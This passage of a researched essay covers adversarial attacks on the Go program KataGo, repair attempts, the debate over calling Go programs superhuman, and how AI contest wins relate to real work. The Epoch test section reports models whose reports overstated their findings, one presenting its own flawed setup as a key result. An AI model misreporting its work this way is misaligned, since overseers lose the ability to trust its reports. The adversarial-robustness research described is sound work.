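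Training the main attacker took about 2,220 V100 GPU-days, at most 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,880. An earlier version used less than 8% and already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. The low compute matters because a program that was simply stronger than KataGo would also beat it, without showing any particular weakness.

### The passing trick

The first attacker took only 20 chip-days to train. It secured one corner, let KataGo occupy the rest of the board and scattered a few stones there that a human opponent would have treated as dead. KataGo then passed, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. The rules scored the board mechanically, without removing dead stones, so most of the empty area touched both colours and counted for neither player. The attacker won with the points from its corner.

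One program trained to beat KataGo won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last move, its network gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by about 86.

Go players can fairly object that KataGo would have won all those games under human rules. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off KataGo's options for human-style play and used the rules it was trained on. KataGo therefore did fail at the task it was set, but the result is little evidence of how well it understands Go. The trick also stopped working when KataGo used even a small amount of search (32 visits).

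The researchers fixed the problem by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had a legal move outside its own completely safe territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched version was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits.

However, the patch created a new weakness. In some positions two groups share their last liberties, and whoever moves there first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. A program that is not allowed to pass eventually has to move there. Another attacker, trained from an early version of KataGo instead of from random values, learned to set up such positions. It beat the patched program this way but lost to the original.

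### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure against the patched program, and the new attacker found a much more serious weakness. It works in stages:

1. The attacker builds a small group that looks dead, inside an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and its own surrounding stones join up in a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
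4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

In one game the researchers analyse, KataGo had 1,600 visits and estimated its winning chances at over 90% before the tenth move. The attacker started its inner group at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost. In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its winning chances at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

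| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used 600 visits in all of these games. Most of its wins were by huge margins, and so were its losses, because it gives up most of the board to set the trap. In the sample games on *Cyclic attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the attack's developers work, it won eight of ten games against an opponent using 4,096 visits, seven of them by more than 100 points. It lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

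More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move even on powerful home hardware. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is far too high for an opponent that plays like a beginner. The 82% probably understates KataGo's weakness. In five of the attacker's nine losses at a million visits, it had reached a won position and then made a mistake. When the researchers had it simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the right move in all five.

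The researchers also tested whether extra search would find the moves that save the ring. They took ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance at 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker had learned to set deeper traps for stronger opponents. The average number of moves between the last chance to save the ring and its capture was 6.4 against an opponent with 1,600 visits and 8.4 against one with ten million. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits on each, and it still chose a losing move every time.

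### Why a ring misleads the network

Wu offered an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong post. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer of the network, a point on the board exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours. To count a large group's liberties, the network probably passes running totals from stone to stone. For example, a stone might receive a count of three from its neighbour to the east, add one liberty of its own and pass four to the west.

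This works if the group branches like a tree, because every count eventually reaches an end. In a ring, the totals can go round again and collect the same liberties two or three times. Suppose a ring has six liberties and the stones around it have eight. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets 12 and predicts that the ring will win the race, when the ring is about to lose. Search corrects this only if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions the network judges correctly, such as those just before the capture.

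Experiments support the main part of this account. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke it by changing the colour of a single stone, without changing any group's safety or number of liberties. The network's evaluation changed dramatically. But Wu put his confidence at just over 70%. When a user in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* pointed out that nobody had examined the network's internals to check, Wu agreed that the account was "not proven". According to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, a later program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network was also vulnerable, so convolution can't be the whole cause.

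Another part of Wu's explanation doesn't depend on the type of network. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. When KataGo plays itself, both sides misjudge a ring in the same way, so neither tries to exploit the mistake. Self-play therefore did little to train the network to count in a more complicated way.

Wu had come across the misjudgement in 2020 or 2021 and found it in other programs as well. Until the attack, nobody knew that a player could produce such positions in almost every game, even though professionals had been studying with KataGo for years.

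### Beating the program that beats KataGo

The attacker is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of its developers, played two games against it and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. The developers also let the public play it on the KGS Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. (Kyu grades count down towards 1 as players improve, and the stronger dan grades count up from there.)

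The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and the professionals would easily beat the attacker, a circle like the one the amateur, the program and the champion formed in Sheet. Under the Elo formula, the attacker's 97.3% winning rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. KataGo's estimated rating is 4,500 at 512 visits and higher at 4,096, so these games alone would put the attacker above 5,100, at least 1,200 points above the best human.

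The attacker's games against people imply a much lower rating. Wang and colleagues estimate that Lee Sedol was rated about 2,070 points above GNU Go, an old program ranked 10 or 11 kyu. Players ranked 17 kyu are weaker than GNU Go but win about half their games against the attacker, which puts it more than 2,000 points below Lee Sedol. The two estimates of its rating are therefore over 3,000 points apart. If the attacker were rated above 5,100, the formula would give a 17-kyu player less than one win in 30 million games.

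No single number can predict both sets of results, and KataGo's own rating would depend on how often it played the attacker.

When the attacker played people, it still predicted their replies with KataGo's network, which must have lost it some games. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the attacker also does badly against some other versions of KataGo, including a very early and weak one. They think this early version survives partly because, like many human beginners, it makes a lot of unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happen to save the ring.

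### Other Go programs

The developers also tested the attacker against two other strong programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which had up to 40,000 visits a move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which had 80,000. FAR AI's *Transfer* lists two of the wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. Since the board has 361 points and the player who moves second gets an extra 6.5, these margins mean the attacker owned the entire board at the end of both games.

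These rates are low but remarkable for a program that loses to novices, and they probably understate the weakness. The attacker had never practised against these opponents and was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* adds that even in won positions the attacker often makes mistakes that KataGo doesn't punish, so it never learns to avoid them, and another program may punish them. Wu tested the weakness more directly by giving ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three networks misjudged them badly.

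Wang and colleagues report that, at about the same time, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero, winning 90% of games when it played without search and 65% at 800 visits. That copy had never played people or KataGo, and estimates of its strength run from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. These results are therefore weaker evidence than the games against KataGo at ten million visits, but they suggest that programs trained like AlphaZero and KataGo often have exploitable weaknesses.

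### A person learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, is an expert player but not a professional. The Financial Times placed him one level below the top amateur ranking. He studied the attacker's games, worked out the method and then played without a computer's help.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, the strongest program then available on KGS | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
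| JBXKata005 | Pelrine gave it 3, 5 and 9 stones | Won with each handicap |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |

JBXKata005 was another developer's version of KataGo. In the one game that Pelrine lost to it, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Wang and colleagues don't say how many visits JBXKata005 used, so the games at 100,000 visits are better evidence about strong settings, though there is only one against each program.

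In the most striking game, Pelrine gave the program nine stones and won with the trick, though he is a much weaker player than Shin, who had needed a two-stone handicap in his favor. A professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, practically every time. A handicap measures the gap between two players only if the weaker one has no such trick.

Carrying it out still takes skill. In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had built his inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned after move 210. Throughout, he had to keep enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game, and make the capture certain before KataGo's search found the danger. Someone who can barely play could not do this, but it doesn't take professional strength. In the *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* thread, one user mentions a 5-kyu player, an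 ordinary club-level amateur, who reported using the trick successfully. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai with it.

In the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, some people doubted that these wins should count as human victories, since a computer had found the method using a large amount of computation. Others replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. Pelrine had to understand the method and apply it in new positions, which is much more than repeating memorised moves. The claim that no human could beat the KataGo of early 2023 with any strategy was false, regardless of where the strategy came from.

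## Attempts to repair the flaw, and whether the programs are superhuman

KataGo misjudges rings because they almost never occur when it plays itself, so the obvious remedy is to add rings to its training games. David Wu, the program's developer, began doing this in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired KataGo and two programs of their own with different defences, and the new attackers beat all three.

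These results matter to the argument over whether to call the programs superhuman. A flaw that returns in a new form after every repair is harder to dismiss than a bug in one version of one program that a few weeks of training could remove for good.

### Adding rings to the training games

Wu's repair changed only a small share of KataGo's training games. At first, about one self-play game in 1,250 started from a hand-made position with a ring already on the board. Players online found more kinds of ring, and Wu added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Two months in, he reported in a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically and were still improving.

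The repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but that attacker had not been trained against it. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the May 2023 network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues continued training it for several months against newer versions of KataGo as they came out. It then won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536.

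In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training games. By May the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which led KataGo into a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its training started from the previous year's attacker and took 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing used to train the network it beat. It was still improving when the researchers stopped.

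### The gift attack

One of the new attacks did not involve a ring. It relies on the superko rule, which forbids a move that restores an earlier position of the whole board, because otherwise two players could go on capturing the same stones for ever. The attack works like this:

1. KataGo adds a second stone next to a single stone of its own, which leaves both open to capture.
2. The attacker captures the pair with one stone.
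3. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would put the board back as it was before the first step, so the superko rule forbids it.
4. One of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

The gift of two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and training the attacker took 6% as much computing as training the network.

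In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of this research, Wu's best guess was that the mistake arises because the same shape appears often enough in real games, where it is harmless, and the choice of superko rule almost never affects the right move. When he changed that rule in the attack positions, the network's predictions did not change. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the attack won none of 200 games.

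### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence was an arms race. Tseng and colleagues started from the 2022 KataGo network and the original attacker. In each round, they first trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker. KataGo played 18% of its training games against that attacker and the rest against itself. Then they froze KataGo and trained the attacker to beat it.

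In the first round, KataGo's results levelled off after only 14 GPU-days. Over all nine rounds its training took 282 GPU-days, while the attackers' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The final program beat every attacker it had trained against, although it rarely won every game. But a new attacker trained against the final program won 90% of games when the program searched little, 59% when it used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536. Training that attacker, including everything it inherited from earlier rounds, took 26% as much computing as the final program's training.

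Another attacker started from an early version of the original one and had not played any of the intermediate programs. With 5% of the defender's computing, it learned to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. It gets KataGo to build a ring held together by "bamboo joints", two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These are normally safe, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can connect by playing beside it. The attacker threatens one joint when the ring is almost out of liberties. KataGo connects, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and it loses the whole ring on the next move. It could have captured one of several attacking stones instead.

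The arms race also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final program at equal search, a lead of about 115 Elo points. That loss is small compared with KataGo's estimated lead of more than 600 points over the best human.

Nine rounds did not cover the remaining cases. One commenter on the LessWrong post had suggested that such a program might keep learning to avoid rings in one corner and then forgetting that lesson while learning about another. Forgetting was not the problem here, since each new version of KataGo still beat all the earlier attackers. Its training data kept the games from every previous round, which probably helped.

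The problem was new variations. Wu points out that rings differ in many ways, including their size, whether they contain an eye, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties each group has. Ten yes-or-no differences would make 1,024 kinds of ring. An attacker settles on the first kind or two that work, so KataGo learns about only a few kinds in each round. Humans see hardly any difference between the variants, because the answer to most of them is to capture the small group inside before the ring is captured.

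Developers have removed some other weaknesses from Go programs. Members of the team behind the original attack give the example of the "flying dagger", a long corner sequence that programs once misplayed and that Shin used against KataGo in 2026. A single sequence is much easier to correct than a flaw that can appear anywhere on the board.

### A different kind of network

The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that convolution caused the flaw. A transformer, unlike a convolutional network, can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer from scratch, using 563 GPU-days. At 32,768 visits it won two of three games against professionals, and FAR AI rates it slightly below superhuman at that setting.

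The original attacker, with no practice against the transformer, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. An expert reproduced by hand both this attack and the larger-ring attack on KataGo's December 2023 network. The result against the transformer is weaker evidence of how much computing an attacker needs to overcome a defence, because this attacker had used more than four times as much computing as the program it beat.

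A mixed design did better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two kinds of network and tested the result on positions from 24 of the original attacker's games. The attack's estimated chance of success fell from about 70% to 24%. But the test used old positions, and KataGo's repairs also did well against old attacks.

Since convolution cannot be the only cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. Wu's idea that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once may not depend on convolution either. He notes that counting liberties without tracking which points are already included is simpler than counting them correctly, and programmers often make the same mistake.

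### What the defences achieved

The table gives the attackers' winning rates as Tseng and colleagues report them. The last column compares the attacker's total training with its target's.

| Program attacked | Attack | Visits | Attacker won | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
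| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

*Beyond the Board* reports that the new attacks took more computing to find than the attack on an undefended KataGo, which is true of those that survive deep search. Counting inherited training, the three that survived it against defended versions of KataGo took between 3,671 and 7,337 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original. The gift and bamboo-joint attackers took less computing than the original, but both did badly once KataGo searched more.

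Extra search helped KataGo less against the attacker than it usually does. When the May 2024 network went from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, which is four doublings, the attacker's winning rate fell from 75% to 56%. Its Elo lead shrank from 191 points to 42, or about 37 points per doubling. According to KataGo's training site, doubling the speed is worth an estimated 150 to 250 points in games between KataGo networks, but that estimate comes from games with a few hundred visits a move, and the benefit shrinks at higher visit counts. Still, Tseng and colleagues compared the two cases directly and found that KataGo needs more extra search to beat its strongest attackers than to beat a copy of itself.

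The defences made attacks take more compute and succeed somewhat less often, and each known attack was easy to block. But none of the defences stopped a new attacker from winning. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks much faster, so that a program can train against many more of them, and using methods that aim for an equilibrium, as the two-player poker programs did. Researchers have used one such method to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go.

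### KataGo since 2024

Volunteers have continued to train KataGo, and its site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026. The release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe experimental support for training transformers and a feature from October 2025 that helps KataGo apply a tactic found late in a line of play to earlier positions. The feature is off by default and is meant for people who step back and forth through a game while analysing it. In a live game, KataGo can't step back, and its search often detects the danger to its ring only after the last chance to save it.

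In August 2026 KataGo's developers released a transformer network. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes the network's analysis as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but does not cover rings. No published attack appears to have targeted a network newer than the one from May 2024, so it is an open question whether the newest networks have the flaw. Tseng and colleagues accepted that a much deeper transformer than theirs might not have it. But the 2023 and 2024 networks were also stronger in ordinary play than earlier ones, and attacks still beat them. It would be surprising if a new attacker found no weakness in the newest networks.

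### The argument that Go programs are not superhuman

The LessWrong post first appeared under the title *Go has been un-solved*. Its author renamed it after commenters objected that a "solved" game is one whose outcome under perfect play is known, which Go has never been. The new title denies that any Go program is (probably) superhuman, and the argument behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. A superhuman player is one that no human can beat.
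2. Amateurs have beaten the strongest Go programs, repeatedly and at settings far above human strength.
3. A win counts wherever the winner got the idea.
4. So no Go program is superhuman.

One commenter disputed the second premise because the original attacker did poorly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which would mean that only KataGo had the flaw. Tony Wang, one of the attack's developers, replied that the attacker still won 3.5% of its games against ELF. By the Elo formula, a player who won 3.5% of games against the top human, then rated 3,828, would be about 580 points weaker but still among the world's top 250. ELF is stronger than any human, so the attacker should be at least that good, yet Wang, a weak amateur, beats it.

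The attacker's 3.5% win rate rests on only five wins in 142 games, but the argument would hold at a much lower rate. A true rate of 1% would still imply a rating of about 3,030, well inside the professional range. Wang's calculation therefore shows that ELF has a serious flaw, and the commenter withdrew the objection. ELF still won more than 96% of those games, so the calculation does not show that it is weak overall.

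The third premise is needed because a computer found the trick that Pelrine used. The post's author compared it to an opening prepared with a computer for a game against Magnus Carlsen. A critic replied that it would be doubtful whether the player deserved credit if the computer had first played millions of games against a perfect copy of Carlsen. The author answered that nobody can memorise every continuation, so the computer would have to supply a general idea, which the player would still need skill to apply, as Pelrine did.

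This leaves the first premise, on which the argument depends. It uses "superhuman" in the third of the four senses, meaning that no human can beat the program by any strategy. The KataGo versions that people beat were not superhuman in that sense.

### The argument that they are

The other side uses "superhuman" in the second sense, meaning that the program would beat the best human most of the time. KataGo does so against anyone who plays ordinary Go, and Shin thought an even game against today's programs was unwinnable. On this view, the ring trick exploits a gap in knowledge of the kind that even very strong players have.

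People may have hidden flaws of their own that nobody has looked for in the same way. The original attacker's training data would correspond to nearly three million games, at the roughly 50 recorded positions per game that KataGo's public training averages. A champion who played ten games a day would need about 800 years to play that many. The champion would also have to forget each game afterwards, because the attackers practised against a frozen program that did not learn between games.

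This is a fair point about the evidence, because no human has ever faced the test that the programs have. But the two cases still differ. The post's author doubts that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit. More importantly, people are known not to share the programs' weakness to the ring.

Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could take over some of its decisions and consistently get a much better result. A program that lost only to a stronger player would still meet this definition. KataGo doesn't, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would save the ring of stones almost every time.

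The two sides agree on almost every fact, and their conclusions are compatible. In even games against opponents who play ordinary Go, KataGo is better than the best human, and some versions of it have lost to amateurs who know the trick. The first conclusion depends on what opponents know. If most players learned to build rings, an unrepaired program's results in ordinary games would get worse even though the program had not changed.

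### Opponents who look for weaknesses

Someone who uses KataGo to study Go can rely on its average-case strength, but a bank that uses a program to detect fraud can't rely on average performance, because people who profit from the program's failures will search for one and repeat it. The bank needs to know how hard it is to find a weakness and how much damage someone can do with it before it is fixed.

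Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been easy to defend. The programs are far stronger than people, an opponent can make only legal moves, and in a game that one side must lose, playing well does not conflict with resisting attack. If defences fail in Go, they conclude, other systems will probably be harder to protect. The inference is reasonable, but their tests favoured the attackers, who could run the target's network on any position and practise against a target that stayed the same. A program would be harder to attack if a company kept it on its own servers, watched for odd behaviour and updated it often. Secrecy alone is not enough, since the original attacker won games against ELF and Leela Zero without having practised against either.

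Developers can also repair a known weakness easily, and KataGo's May 2024 network had largely stopped losing to the attacks Wu added in February. That works well in Go, where discovering a weakness means losing a game. Where the first failure would be a disaster, the repair comes too late, and a long record of wins against ordinary opponents is little help in estimating how likely that failure is.

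## From contest results to real work

For a program built to play one game, a contest win predicts nothing about other work. Even if KataGo had no weaknesses, it could only play Go, and Chinook, Deep Blue and the poker programs were just as narrow. Brown and Sandholm had to build a new program, Pluribus, to go from two poker players to six. Some methods did carry over, but people had to adapt them, as when Meta's researchers used the regret technique from poker in Diplomacy.

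The language models that won contests in 2025 and 2026 can also do many other kinds of work. OpenAI trained neither of its models for the 2025 university programming finals, where they solved all 12 problems. GPT-6 Astra, a general product, got a perfect score on Vals AI's informatics olympiad test. OpenAI says it also fills in online forms, updates customer records and installs software. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. A contest tests only a few of such a model's abilities, so the result may not represent the rest well.

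A high score in one skill does not perfectly represent even closely related skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

The gap between contest results and real work is larger at OpenAI, whose system beat every human finalist at AtCoder in 2026. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

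### Two judgements about the 2025 olympiad

In mathematics, people drew conclusions from AI results at the 2025 olympiad that later events could confirm or refute. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* presented the results as a breakthrough. Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and Google DeepMind, thought mathematicians were less than a year away from using AI on unsolved research problems.

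Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that observers had learned very little from the same results, mainly because of the exam's mix of problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal". The AI systems solved the five problems rated 5 to 25 and failed the only other one, rated 50. A system that could handle problems up to 25 and one that could handle problems up to 45 would both have scored 35 points. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024.

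The proofs contained few surprises. The easiest problem was the most awkward for the models. A person can see that removing a line from the edge of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, which reduces the problem to a small case. Google's and OpenAI's models took paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems (computer scientist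 Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, settled a question from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the more general hypothesis for the proof checker Lean.

Jung's date was about right, but he greatly underestimated the scale of what was coming. The year he gave ended about seven weeks before the Navier–Stokes proof, but he was talking about using AI on unsolved problems, which is much easier than solving one of the most famous. By August, Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, could already mention new mathematical results from an OpenAI system with proofs that anyone could check.

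Epoch AI's argument holds up too, since it was about what one exam could reveal, not how fast AI would improve. Anyone who took it as a reason to expect slow progress would have been badly wrong. With only one submission per problem, the models wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary language that no computer could check. Epoch AI treated this as the olympiad's one real advance. It looks more important now than it did then, because that kind of reliability matters a great deal to a project in which thousands of agents build on one another's partial results.

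The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that AI skill in mathematics reached beyond examinations, but weaker evidence that a contest win predicts such skill. The systems were about a year newer than the ones that won gold, so the 2025 result was at most a sign of a trend. Companies also announce the problems their agents solve, but outsiders do not know how many others the agents tried. Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did less of the inventive work than the headline suggests, though carrying out the proof was still far beyond anything at an olympiad.

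### Tests on ordinary work

While AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations, they were failing at the daily work of a small research organisation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's staff gave models tasks from their own work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. For each task, the staff listed what they would expect of a colleague's work and counted how many of these expectations the model's output met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

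In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six recent models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task.

A model can have a high average score and still complete no tasks, because a task succeeds only if every item is right. Suppose a task has 20 items and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently. It will meet all 20 in about 2% of attempts. At 95% per item, it will do so in 36% of attempts, and at 99%, in 82%. Real items are not independent, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting mainly the easy ones. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the number of tasks AI can take over may stay near zero for a long time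 and then rise quickly.

"None on any task" also sounds worse than it is, because Epoch removes tasks from the set once AI has mastered them. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task when Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The work is also held to the standard of an employee who knows the organisation's habits, which a capable newcomer might not meet either. Two Claude models did match an outside contractor at analysing a data centre.

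For the second test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method has an AI system learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, and both models' reports overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but still did not fully match the human method, and they already knew of it, which spoils the comparison.

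This bar is higher than it looks, because researchers try many ideas and publish the methods that work. A human researcher with the same budget and no knowledge of the paper would probably also fall short most of the time. The result is good evidence that these models could not invent a strong method on demand, but only weak evidence that they were worse at it than a typical researcher.

### What a contest does for the contestant

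Contest organisers choose a problem that they know people can solve in a few hours. A contestant who is stuck can be sure that a solution exists, whereas a researcher may be stuck because the conjecture is false or the question was a bad one. Contests therefore do not test the ability to find and formulate a good problem. The famous proofs of 2026 do not test it either, since mathematicians had picked out those problems, stated them exactly and agreed on their importance long before.

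METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tested this more directly. Its best-known measure rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks to that measure, including some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one such task in which models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the tests and found none useful. In another task, models marked philosophical arguments less well than people did.

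Contest rules also define what counts as a good answer, which people at work often have to infer. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model included too much information to communicate anything well, while an Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart.

Contests are short. Students at the mathematical olympiad have nine hours for six problems, while a research project can take months or years. AI developers have partly got round this by using many agents at once. For example, 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time in total. But this works only when a project can be divided into pieces, and it helps less when each step has to wait for the result of the last, as it often does in experimental work.

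The most serious omission from contests may be the need to check one's own work, since the organisers tell contestants whether they are right. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A programming contest would have rejected the flawed work within seconds. Hong also found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

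The evidence is thinnest on working with people. The best of it still comes from Cicero's games, in which the program changed a human player's mind about half as often as another person did. The olympiads and programming contests don't measure this skill. Epoch AI's attempt to list everything that researchers at a leading AI company do came to over sixty tasks in six categories, and a programming contest resembles only a few of them.

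### Can someone check the answer?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose a simpler way to divide what AI does well from what it does badly, based on a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an earlier article on their site, AI as Normal Technology, drew on two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but expert reviewers rejected both resulting papers.

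There is good reason to expect such a divide, because developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a model's successful attempts. This requires a quick and accurate signal of success. Tests provide one for programs and proof checkers provide one for proofs, but nobody can tell for months whether a research direction was a good choice.

Checking also helps when a trained model is in use. A system that makes hundreds of attempts has to pick out the few good ones, as NVIDIA's did at the mathematical olympiad. NVIDIA's informatics system gained far more from a judge that scored every part of a problem than from one that reported only success or failure.

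The proposal fits most of the evidence above, but the best case against it starts with paid freelance work. For the Remote Labor Index, AI agents carry out real projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and video, and human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. Most of this work can't be checked automatically. When the index first appeared, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice the figure for the next best model, Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 still fails on about five projects in six, but a sixfold rise is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier.

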